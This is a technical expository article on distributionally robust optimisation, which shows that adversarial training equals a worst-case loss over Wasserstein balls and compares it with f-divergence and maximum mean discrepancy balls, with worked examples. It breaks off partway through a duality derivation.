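# Distributionally robust optimisation with Wasserstein and maximum mean discrepancy balls as a basis for adversarial training

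## Background: average loss, adversarial examples and two distances between distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The decision-maker fixes a set of plausible distributions, finds the highest expected loss each decision could have under any of them, and picks the decision for which this loss is lowest. In machine learning, the decision is a choice of model parameters, and the plausible distributions are usually those close to the distribution of the training data.

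The idea comes from operations research. Most accounts trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor (a trader who must order stock before seeing demand) and assumed that only the mean and variance of demand were known. In 2010, Delage and Ye allowed for errors in estimating the mean and covariance. Their set contains every distribution whose mean lies in an ellipsoid around the sample mean and whose spread stays below a multiple of the sample covariance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that very different distributions can share the same mean and covariance, so a set defined by these moments keeps implausible members even when data are plentiful. Much later work therefore uses a ball, which contains all distributions within a given radius of a reference distribution. A ball can shrink to the reference distribution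 alone as the radius goes to zero.

### Average loss and why it is optimistic

Write $\xi$ for a data point, $\theta$ for the parameters of a model, and $l(\theta,\xi)$ for the loss that the model incurs on that point. If the data follow a distribution $P_0$, the quantity of interest is the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[l(\theta,\xi)]$, the average over all the data that $P_0$ could produce. Nobody knows $P_0$. What a modeller has is a sample $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$, and the natural stand-in for $P_0$ is the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/N$ on each sample point:

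$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \delta_{\xi_i},$$

where $\delta_x$ is the distribution with all its mass at $x$. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the $\theta$ that minimises the expected loss under $\hat P$, which is just the average loss on the training data.

For a fixed $\theta$ the training average is an honest estimate: over many repeated samples it comes out right on average. The minimum over $\theta$ is not. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the short argument. The minimising $\theta$ can adapt to the accidents of the sample, so

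$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[l(\theta,\xi)]\Big]\;\le\;\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[l(\theta,\xi)],$$

where the outer expectation on the left runs over random samples. Suppose there are only two candidate models, both with true expected loss 1, and that each one's training average comes out at 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, independently. Whoever picks the model with the lower average will see 0.5 three times in four, and 0.75 on average, for a model whose true loss is 1. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

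More data would weaken the curse. But a model may also be used on data that follows a different distribution from its training data, for example when a robot trained in simulation is deployed in a real building or a hospital buys a new scanner.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A harsher kind of mismatch arises when somebody wants the model to fail. An adversarial example is an existing data point with a small perturbation, chosen to make the model predict wrongly. The usual response is adversarial training, which perturbs each training input within a set limit so as to make the loss as large as possible, and then fits the model to the perturbed inputs. As a formula,

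$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\sup_{\|u-\xi_i\|\le\varepsilon} l(\theta,u).$$

Here sup, the supremum, is the largest value, or the least upper bound if no point attains it, and $\|u-\xi_i\|$ is the distance from the original point $\xi_i$ to its replacement $u$. In image classification, the attacker normally changes the image but not the label.

The formula describes a game in which a learner minimises the loss and an attacker maximises it. The attacker, called the pointwise adversary, may move each data point by at most $\varepsilon$ and cannot transfer unused distance from one point to another. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, describe this game as a special case of DRO over a Wasserstein ball. The next section derives this connection.

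### DRO between the average and the worst case

Let $\mathcal X$ be the domain, the set of all possible data points, and let $\mathcal K$ be the ambiguity set, the set of distributions the learner guards against. Three problems differ only in what the learner minimises.

| Approach | Problem |
|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | $\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i} l(\theta,\xi_i)$ |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | $\min_\theta \sup_{P\in\mathcal K}\mathbb{E}_P[l(\theta,\xi)]$ |
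| Worst-case robust optimisation | $\min_\theta \sup_{u\in\mathcal X} l(\theta,u)$ |

For any fixed $\theta$, and any ambiguity set that contains $\hat P$, the three objectives come in increasing order:

$$\frac1N\sum_i l(\theta,\xi_i)\;\le\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal K}\mathbb{E}_P[l(\theta,\xi)]\;\le\;\sup_{u\in\mathcal X} l(\theta,u).$$

The left inequality holds because $\hat P$ is one of the distributions in the set. The right one holds because an expected loss is a weighted average of losses, which cannot exceed the largest loss. If $\mathcal K$ contains only $\hat P$, DRO is empirical risk minimisation. If $\mathcal K$ contains every distribution on $\mathcal X$, the adversary can put all the mass on the worst point, and DRO becomes worst-case robust optimisation.

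Worst-case robust optimisation is often useless for learning. In a classification problem where $\mathcal X$ contains every pairing of an image with a label, each image also appears with a wrong label, so every classifier errs somewhere and the maximum error doesn't distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. In *Adversarially Robust Kernel Smoothing*, Zhu, Nemmour and colleagues (2022) also consider the maximum loss over the domain too pessimistic and the average loss fragile under a shift in distribution, and they look for a method between these two extremes.

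A small example, which later sections also use, illustrates the gap. There are two data points, 0 and 2, each with weight 1/2. The domain is the interval from −3 to 3, and the loss at the point $u$ is $u^2$. The model parameters are fixed, so only the adversary makes a choice. The average loss is $(0+4)/2=2$, and the worst case over the domain is 9, at either end of the interval. A DRO objective lies between 2 and 9, inclusive, and depends on the distance that defines the ball and on the ball's radius, which is always 0.5 here.

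### Why reweighting the data is not enough

One large family of distances compares two distributions by the ratio of their probabilities. These are the f-divergences, which many papers write as φ-divergences. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, define the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ as

$$D_\varphi(P,Q)=\int \varphi\!\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)dQ$$

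when $P$ puts no mass where $Q$ has none, and as infinity otherwise. The function $\varphi$ is convex: $\varphi(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\varphi(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the χ² divergence.

The clause about infinity causes a problem when $Q$ is the empirical distribution, which has mass only on the $N$ training points. Any $P$ with mass on another input is then infinitely far away, so no ball of finite radius contains it. The adversary can only change the weights of the training points. In the small example, a member of such a ball puts weight $p$ on the point 2 and the rest on 0, for an expected loss of $4p$. With the χ² divergence and a radius of 0.5, the largest allowed $p$ is about 0.85 and the worst expected loss is about 3.41. With a radius of 1 or more, the worst expected loss is 4. It can't go higher, even though the domain contains points with loss 9, because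 no training point lies beyond 2.

If a ball contains the true distribution $P_0$, the worst expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss. But a continuous $P_0$ puts no mass on any finite set of points, so a ball that only reweights the data cannot contain it. Staib and Jegelka conclude that DRO with an f-divergence ball of this kind cannot directly certify performance on new data.

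They state the problem for every f-divergence, which is slightly too strong. Under the more general definition in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, the divergence stays finite for some choices of $\varphi$ even when mass appears at new points. The problem remains for the Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences, but not for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A total variation ball includes distributions that put mass on unseen inputs, unless one adds the same-support condition separately, as much of the literature does.

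Total variation does not help much, though, because it ignores how far mass moves. In the example, a total variation ball of radius 0.5 lets the adversary move the entire half-unit of mass at 0 to 3, for an expected loss of $(9+4)/2=6.5$. Moving that mass from 0 to only 0.001 would give the same total variation distance. Modelling small perturbations requires a distance between distributions that takes account of the distance between data points.

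### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance starts from a picture of two piles of sand. One pile has the shape of the distribution $Q$, the other the shape of $P$, and the question is how cheaply one can reshape the first into the second. A transport plan records how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. Mathematically the plan is a coupling: a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(x,y)$ in which $x$, taken alone, has distribution $P$ and $y$, taken alone, has distribution $Q$. Let $\Pi(P,Q)$ be the set of all couplings and $d(x,y)$ the distance between points. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$, for $p\ge1$, is

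$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(x,y)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where inf, the infimum, is the counterpart of sup for minimisation. Order 1 averages the distances travelled, and order 2 takes the root of the average squared distance. For order infinity, the longest journey in the plan replaces the average:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\operatorname{ess\,sup}_\pi\, d(x,y).$$

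The essential supremum, ess sup, is the largest distance after ignoring journeys that carry no mass.

Take $\hat P$ from the example, with half its mass at 0 and half at 2, and compare it with the distribution $Q$ that has half its mass at 0 and half at 3. Every transport plan between them comes down to one number $a$, the mass that goes from 0 to 3. An equal mass $a$ must then go from 2 back to 0 to fill the hole, and the remaining $\tfrac12-a$ at 2 goes to 3. For order 1 the cost is

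$$3a+2a+\left(\tfrac12-a\right)=\tfrac12+4a,$$

which is smallest at $a=0$: leave the mass at 0 alone and push the mass at 2 one step to the right. So $W_1=0.5$. The same plan is best for order 2, where the cost is $\tfrac12\cdot1^2$ and $W_2=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. For order infinity only the length of the longest journey counts, and $W_\infty=1$.

The distribution $Q$ therefore lies just inside the order-1 ball of radius 0.5 and outside the balls of order 2 and order infinity with the same radius. Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey that, for any two distributions, $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows and tends to $W_\infty$. A higher order at the same radius thus gives a smaller ball and a weaker adversary.

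The orders differ most when a small amount of mass moves a long distance. Suppose the adversary takes mass 1/6 away from 0 and adds mass 1/6 at 3. The order-1 distance is $3\times\tfrac16=0.5$, again within the budget. The order-2 distance is $\sqrt{5/6}\approx0.91$. It comes from sending 1/6 from 0 to 2 and another 1/6 from 2 to 3, which gives a mean squared distance of $(4+1)/6$. Sending 1/6 directly from 0 to 3 produces the same final distribution but gives a larger mean squared distance of $9/6$. The order-infinity distance is 2, and it would still be 2 if the mass were a millionth instead of a sixth. If instead both data points shift right by 0.5, all the mass moves the same distance and all three distances equal 0.5.

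### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) involves no transport. It turns each distribution into a function and measures how far apart the two functions are.

The tool for this is a kernel, a symmetric function $k(x,y)$ that scores the similarity of two points. A kernel must be positive definite: for any points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any real numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the sum $\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(x_i,x_j)$ must not be negative. The usual example is the Gaussian kernel of width $s$,

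$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the points coincide and fades towards 0 as they separate.

Fix one argument of the kernel and let the other vary, and the result is a function $k(x,\cdot)$, a bump centred at $x$ in the Gaussian case. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, written $\mathcal H$. It has an inner product with $\langle k(x,\cdot),k(y,\cdot)\rangle=k(x,y)$. Hence the reproducing property, $f(x)=\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle$: evaluating a function in the space at a point is the same as taking an inner product with the bump at that point. The norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}=\sqrt{\langle f,f\rangle}$ works as a measure of roughness, since the reproducing property gives

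$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\,\|k(x,\cdot)-k(y,\cdot)\|_{\mathcal H},$$

and a function with a small norm cannot change much between points that the kernel scores as similar.

The mean embedding of a distribution $P$ is the average bump, $\mu_P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[k(x,\cdot)]$. It encodes the expectation of every function in the space, because $\mathbb{E}_P[f]=\langle f,\mu_P\rangle$. The MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings, $\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|_{\mathcal H}$. Squaring it and multiplying out gives a closed formula,

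$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

with $x,x'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $y,y'$ independently from $Q$. With samples in hand, one replaces each expectation by an average. There is no search over transport plans, whereas computing the Wasserstein distance between two finite samples means solving an optimisation problem.

For two point masses at $a$ and $b$ and a Gaussian kernel, the formula collapses to

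$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\delta_a,\delta_b)=2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

With $s=1$, point masses 0.5 apart have an MMD of about 0.48, those 1 apart about 0.89, and those 3 apart about 1.41. For short moves, the MMD is close to the distance divided by $s$. After a few widths it levels off at $\sqrt2$, and moving the mass further barely increases it. An adversary can shift a sixth of the total mass from 0 to 3 with an order-1 Wasserstein budget of 0.5, and more than a third with an MMD budget of 0.5 at $s=1$.

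Both the kernel and the radius need care. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of the linear kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, whose function space contains only linear functions. Two normal distributions with the same mean then have an MMD of zero however much their variances differ, so every ball around one contains the other. The Gaussian kernel avoids this because it gives distinct distributions distinct mean embeddings. However, the same paper shows that a ball of radius 2 contains every distribution, which turns DRO back into worst-case robust optimisation. In the closed formula, the first two terms are at most 1 each and the last cannot be positive, so a radius of $\sqrt2$ is already enough, and a radius of 0.5 is about 35% of that.

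### One family that holds both

Although their definitions look unrelated, the order-1 Wasserstein distance and the MMD belong to one family, the integral probability metrics. Choose a class $\mathcal F$ of test functions, and measure how far apart two distributions can drive the expectation of a single test function:

$$D_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|.$$

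If $\mathcal F$ is the unit ball of an RKHS, meaning all functions with $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\le1$, the result is the MMD. The difference in expectations equals $\langle f,\mu_P-\mu_Q\rangle_{\mathcal H}$, which is largest when $f$ has norm 1 and points along $\mu_P-\mu_Q$, so the maximum is $\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|_{\mathcal H}$.

If $\mathcal F$ consists of the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, those that satisfy $|f(x)-f(y)|\le d(x,y)$ everywhere, the result is $W_1$. Under any coupling, $\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$ is the average of $f(x)-f(y)$, which cannot exceed the average of $d(x,y)$. The difference in expectations is therefore at most $W_1$, the smallest average distance over all couplings. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, some test function always attains this bound. In the example above, $f(u)=u$ has expectation 1 under $\hat P$ and 1.5 under $Q$, and the difference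 of 0.5 equals the transport distance calculated there.

Total variation is also in the family, with bounded functions as its tests. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that it is the only f-divergence in the family, apart from a trivial one that is infinite whenever the distributions differ. They also show that $D_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$ is large when a classifier from $\mathcal F$ can easily tell samples of $P$ from samples of $Q$.

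In DRO, the loss function can itself serve as a test function. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing it by $L$ puts it in the class that defines $W_1$, so the expected loss can rise by at most $L\varepsilon$ anywhere in an order-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The loss $u^2$ has slope at most 6 on the interval from −3 to 3, so with radius 0.5 the expected loss cannot exceed $2+6\times0.5=5$. The distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 3 lies in the ball and has expected loss 4.5, so the worst case is between 4.5 and 5.

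## Standard adversarial training as a worst case over nearby distributions

The attacker in adversarial training works on one input at a time and never deals with distributions. All the same, the loss that this attacker causes equals the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball around the data, provided that the distance has order infinity:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l(\theta,u)]\;=\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\sup_{\|u-\xi_i\|\le\varepsilon}l(\theta,u).$$

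### Why the two are equal

To show that the left side is at least as large as the right, let $u_i$ be a point within $\varepsilon$ of the data point $\xi_i$ that maximises the loss, or nearly maximises it if no point attains the supremum. The distribution with mass $1/N$ on each $u_i$ lies in the ball, because sending the mass at $\xi_i$ to $u_i$ is a transport plan that moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$. Its expected loss can be made arbitrarily close to the right side.

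For the other direction, take any $P$ in the ball. Some transport plan turns $\hat P$ into $P$ without moving any mass further than $\varepsilon$. The plan may split the mass at $\xi_i$ among several destinations, but they all lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\xi_i$, so the loss at each is at most the supremum for $\xi_i$ on the right side. Averaging these bounds over the plan shows that $\mathbb E_P[l(\theta,u)]$ is at most the right side. Since the equality holds for every $\theta$, minimising either side over $\theta$ is the same training problem.

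In the running example, the mass at 0 can move anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and the mass at 2 anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5. Moving them to 0.5 and 2.5 gives the worst-case value, $(0.25+6.25)/2=3.25$. Moving the mass at 0 to −0.5 instead, or splitting it equally between −0.5 and 0.5, gives the same value.

One can describe the same ball with a transport cost in place of a distance. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, name this cost as the most popular choice:

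$$c_\varepsilon(u,x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d(u,x)\le\varepsilon,\\ \infty & \text{if } d(u,x)>\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

A transport plan then has transport cost 0 if it moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$, and infinite cost otherwise. The minimum transport cost from $\hat P$ to $P$ is 0 exactly when $W_\infty(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon$, so every finite upper bound on it, including 0, gives the order-infinity ball. Subtracting the transport cost from the expected loss has the same effect as bounding it, because the penalty is 0 inside the ball and infinite outside.

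*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly different cost. The cost equals the distance up to $\varepsilon$ and is infinite beyond it, and the average cost must be at most $\varepsilon$. The infinite cost rules out moving any point farther than $\varepsilon$, so the limit on the average adds no further restriction. The worst case is again the adversarial training loss.

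### Larger balls at the same radius

Since the Wasserstein distance never decreases as its order rises, the order-infinity ball lies inside the order-2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the order-1 ball. A supremum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

$$\text{adversarial loss}=\sup_{W_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\le\;\sup_{W_2\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\le\;\sup_{W_1\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l].$$

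If a model's worst expected loss over the order-2 ball is 0.3, its adversarial loss on the same data with the same $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.3. However, a low adversarial loss does not put an upper limit on the worst expected loss over the order-2 ball.

In the running example, with radius 0.5, the adversary's best moves are these:

| Order | Mass at 0 goes to | Mass at 2 goes to | Worst expected loss |
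|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.71 | 3.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |

The next section derives the order-2 value. For order 1, moving mass from 2 raises the loss by at most 5 per unit of distance, and moving mass from 0 raises it by at most 3. Moving mass a mean distance of 0.5 can therefore add at most 2.5 to the original average loss of 2. Moving all the mass at 2 to the end of the interval achieves this maximum.

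At both finite orders, the adversary does not move the point at 0. The loss $u^2$ is flat there and steep at 2, so moving a point the same distance raises the loss more at 2. The pointwise adversary would also gain by moving the point at 0 less and the point at 2 further, but it cannot transfer distance between points.

In 2017, Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, described the finite-order adversary as one who perturbs all the training points jointly under a shared budget:

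$$\max_{u_1,\dots,u_N}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l(\theta,u_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d(u_i,\xi_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

This is very nearly the DRO worst case. The exact worst distribution may split one data point between two destinations, which the formula doesn't allow. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, the difference is at most $LD/N$, where $D$ is the furthest a single point can move.

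The constraint also allows the perturbations to be very uneven across points. An adversary that perturbs only one point can move it by $N^{1/p}\varepsilon$, if the domain is large enough. With 10,000 images and order $p = 2$, that is a hundred times the limit for a pointwise adversary.

How an adversary would actually divide the budget depends on the loss. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, work this out for orders above 1 and a small radius. Let $g_i$ be the size of the loss gradient at data point $i$, that is, how fast the loss rises when the input moves in the worst direction, and let $q$ satisfy $1/p+1/q=1$. To first order, the adversary moves point $i$ by

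$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{g_i}{\bar g}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \bar g=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N g_j^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

For order 2, the distance each point moves is proportional to its gradient. The gradients in the running example are 0 and 4, so $\bar g=\sqrt8$ and the points move by 0 and 0.71, as in the table. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, and every point with a nonzero gradient moves by $\varepsilon$.

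For an adversary that aims to cause misclassifications, the gradient matters less than the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and their distances to the nearest misclassified input are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 2. A pointwise adversary with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can turn two of them into errors. An order-2 adversary with the same $\varepsilon$ can move the images by a total squared distance of up to $4\times0.25=1$. Moving the first three to their nearest misclassified inputs takes only $0.01+0.04+0.81=0.86$, so this adversary can cause three errors. Images that the classifier already gets wrong don't need to be moved.

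Bai and colleagues call the finite-order adversary strictly stronger than the pointwise one and cite Staib and Jegelka, who prove only that it is at least as strong. The larger balls contain more distributions, but the worst case need not be higher. If the loss in the running example were $u$ instead of $u^2$, each unit of distance would add the same amount wherever the adversary used it, and the worst case would be 1.5 for all three orders.

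### Keeping the labels fixed

In classification a data point is a pair $(x,y)$ of an input and a label. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the transport cost to stop the adversary from changing the label:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=c_x(x,x')+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise, so any plan of finite cost leaves all labels unchanged. Infinite costs can also confine an attack to part of an input. For example, setting the cost of changing any pixel outside one corner of an image to infinity models an attacker who can alter only that corner.

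An infinite label cost also prevents the adversary from changing how common each class is, as Kim and Kwon point out. Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data have a disease, and the model is then used in a clinic where 20% do. The clinic's distribution lies outside every ball of finite radius, even if sick patients there look exactly like sick patients in the training data.

If the label cost $\kappa$ is finite, so that the distance is $\|x-x'\|+\kappa\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}$, the outcome depends heavily on the order of the Wasserstein ball. In the order-infinity ball, nothing changes as long as $\kappa>\varepsilon$, because changing a point's label would move it further than $\varepsilon$. Once $\kappa\le\varepsilon$, the adversary can change every label. In a problem with two classes, it can then make every prediction wrong, so every classifier has a worst-case error of 100%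 and the objective is as uninformative as worst-case robust optimisation.

A finite order $p$ makes the transition gradual. Changing the labels of a fraction $f$ of the data, without moving any inputs, uses $f\kappa^p$ of the budget $\varepsilon^p$, so the adversary can change up to a fraction $(\varepsilon/\kappa)^p$ of the labels. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\kappa=2$, this is a quarter of the labels for order 1 and a sixteenth for order 2. This is a reasonable model of data with some mislabelled examples. If the loss grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer, as cross-entropy does, the adversary gains most by changing the labels of confidently classified points. Training against this adversary therefore discourages extreme confidence.

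### How the connection developed

Staib and Jegelka worked in parallel with Sinha and colleagues in 2017. Sinha and colleagues penalised the adversary for transport instead of imposing a hard limit, and described the adversarial training objective as a constrained version of their own problem. Staib and Jegelka proved that this objective equals the worst-case expected loss over the Wasserstein ball of order infinity, and is at most the worst-case expected loss over the ball of any other order $p$ with the same radius $\varepsilon$. The inequality holds because moving each input to its worst neighbour within $\varepsilon$ is a transport plan whose mean $p$-th power distance is at most $\varepsilon^p$, so the resulting distribution lies in the order-$p$ ball. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, from 2018, also treats the usual Wasserstein robustness as a stronger notion than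 standard adversarial robustness.

Staib and Jegelka also trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. Their algorithm learns a separate perturbation allowance for each image. As they raised the order from 2 to 7, these allowances clustered around the overall limit of 0.1, in line with the equality at infinity. But when they tested the networks with an iterated pointwise attack, ordinary adversarial training with an iterated attack gave the lowest error, and their DRO methods did worse.

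This doesn't contradict the inequality, which compares two losses of the same model. Training against different adversaries produces different models, and the model most robust to an adversary with a shared budget isn't necessarily the most robust to one with a per-input limit. Staib and Jegelka suggest this as a possible explanation, but also note that their algorithm may not have reached the optimum.

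Some popular variants of adversarial training still did not fit the DRO framework. TRADES, for example, penalises the change in the model's prediction between an input and its perturbed version. This penalty depends on both inputs, whereas a DRO objective evaluates the loss at a single point drawn from the shifted distribution. Bui and colleagues solve this by replacing each data point $(x,y)$ with a triple $(x,x,y)$. The adversary may move one copy of $x$, but changing the other copy or the label has infinite cost, so the loss can compare the perturbed input with the original. With their truncated cost, TRADES and MART both become special cases of DRO. MART gives more weight to inputs for which the model puts low probability on the correct class. A later section covers the training algorithm they built on this framework.

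### When the true distribution replaces the sample

The proof above dealt with $N$ data points. If the ball is centred on the true distribution $P_0$ instead, two steps need more care. The largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ must be a measurable function of $x$, since otherwise its expectation is undefined. The choice of a worst neighbour for each $x$ must also be measurable, or the moved mass does not form a distribution. Staib and Jegelka state their result for a general distribution but assume that a map sending each input to its worst neighbour exists.

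*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a Borel set $A$ such that the points within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ do not form a Borel set. Borel sets are the sets to which a probability distribution normally assigns a probability, so if a classifier gives the wrong label exactly on $A$, its adversarial error is undefined in the standard framework.

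They repair the equality under the following conditions on a nonnegative loss:

- In a complete, separable metric space, the loss must be upper semi-analytic in the input. This means that the set where it exceeds any given threshold is a continuous image of a Borel set. The distributions must also assign probabilities to the universally measurable sets, a larger collection that includes all such images.
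- In $\mathbb R^d$ with a distance that comes from a norm, it is enough for the loss to be Lebesgue measurable in the input.
- If, in the setting of the first condition, the loss is also upper semicontinuous, so that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps, then some map attains the worst case by sending each input to a single destination. An adversary who randomises gains nothing.

Every Borel measurable function is upper semi-analytic, and every continuous function is upper semicontinuous. A network with continuous activations and cross-entropy loss therefore meets all the conditions, so practitioners can ignore the issue. It matters in theoretical work that optimises over all measurable classifiers. Kim and Kwon start from the distributional form because they consider the pointwise form not rigorous enough in that setting. They use the distributional form to derive central limit theorems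 for the adversarial training risk, which describe how the risk computed from a sample fluctuates around its mean.

### Per-input limits and average budgets

A per-input limit suits an attacker who has to get away with each alteration separately. Kim and Kwon list several such real attacks, including stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition and voice commands that humans cannot hear. Leaving a thousand stop signs unaltered doesn't let an attacker cover the next one completely, and an attacker with only one input has no others to alter less in exchange for altering that one more.

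Another reason to limit the perturbation of each input is that training keeps the labels fixed. This is sound for small perturbations, which leave the correct label unchanged, but an average budget lets a few images move very far. A picture of a cat may become a picture of a dog still labelled "cat", and the loss then penalises the model for correctly classifying it as a dog.

An average budget is most justified for natural shifts. When a hospital replaces a scanner, most images may change slightly and a few a great deal. A limit on every input would have to be large enough for the worst of these, and would then allow the adversary to change all the others by as much, whereas an average budget can stay small. The same applies when most users submit honest inputs and a few tamper heavily. If a shift instead affects all inputs equally, as when a sensor adds a constant offset, the Wasserstein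 distance is the same for every order, and the order-infinity ball is the smallest one that contains the shifted distribution.

Sampling error is another reason to prefer finite orders. Suppose the population consists of two well-separated clusters of equal weight, and 49% of the sample falls in one of them. Matching the sample to the population then requires moving 1% of the mass across the gap, so the order-infinity distance between them is at least the width of the gap, while the order-1 distance can be as little as a hundredth of that width.

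Staib and Jegelka argue for training with a radius larger than the pointwise attacker's limit $\varepsilon_2$. If the population lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the sample in $W_p$, a ball of radius $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ around the sample contains every distribution that the attacker can produce from the population. The worst expected loss over that ball therefore bounds the adversarial loss on new data as well.

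Protection against a per-input attacker also carries over, in part, to shifts with a small average. Let $\mu$ be the order-1 distance between the original distribution and the shifted one. The best transport plan can move at most a fraction $\mu/R$ of the mass further than $R$, because otherwise the mean distance would exceed $\mu$. All other mass stays within $R$ of where it started. This gives a bound that appears in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025):

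$$\text{error after the shift}\;\le\;\text{adversarial error with limit }R\;+\;\frac{\mu}{R}.$$

With a mean shift of 0.02 and $R=0.5$, the extra term is four percentage points. A larger $R$ reduces this term but raises the adversarial error. Since the bound holds for every $R$, one can choose the value that minimises the sum.

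## Duality: how a worst-case distribution becomes a perturbation of each training example

Computing the worst case against a pointwise adversary takes one maximisation per data point. A Wasserstein ball of finite order looks much harder to handle, because it contains infinitely many distributions, including continuous ones, and even deciding whether a given distribution belongs to it can be impractical. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues point out that computing a Wasserstein distance is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula), even when one distribution is uniform on a cube and the other has only two points.

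Strong duality replaces the search over distributions with one maximisation per data point, as in adversarial training, and a minimisation over a single number γ.

Fix the model parameters and write $l(u)$ for the loss at $u$. Let $c(u,x)\ge0$ be the cost of moving a unit of mass from $x$ to $u$, with $c(x,x)=0$, and let $W_c(P,\hat P)$ be the least average cost of turning $\hat P$ into $P$. The adversary may choose any $P$ for which this cost is at most a budget $\rho$. With $c=d^p$ and $\rho=\varepsilon^p$, these distributions form the order-$p$ Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Under mild conditions, for every $\rho>0$,

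$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[l(u)]\;=\;\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\,\sup_{u\in\mathcal X}\big[l(u)-\gamma\,c(u,\xi_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

The problem on the right is the dual. Its inner supremum at a data point $x$, written $l_\gamma(x)$, is a robust surrogate loss. It is never below $l(x)$, because the supremum includes $x$ itself, where the transport penalty is zero.

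### The easy direction

The left side cannot exceed the right, a fact known as weak duality. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove it in a few lines. Take any $P$ in the ball, any $\gamma\ge0$, and a transport plan $\pi$ that carries mass from $x$ to $u$, turns $\hat P$ into $P$ and costs at most $\rho$ on average. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
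\mathbb E_P[l(u)] &= \mathbb E_\pi\big[l(u)-\gamma c(u,x)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_\pi[c(u,x)]\\
&\le \mathbb E_\pi\big[l(u)-\gamma c(u,x)\big]+\gamma\rho\\
&\le \mathbb E_\pi\big[l_\gamma(x)\big]+\gamma\rho\\
&= \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l_\gamma(\xi_i)+\gamma\rho .
\end{aligned}$$

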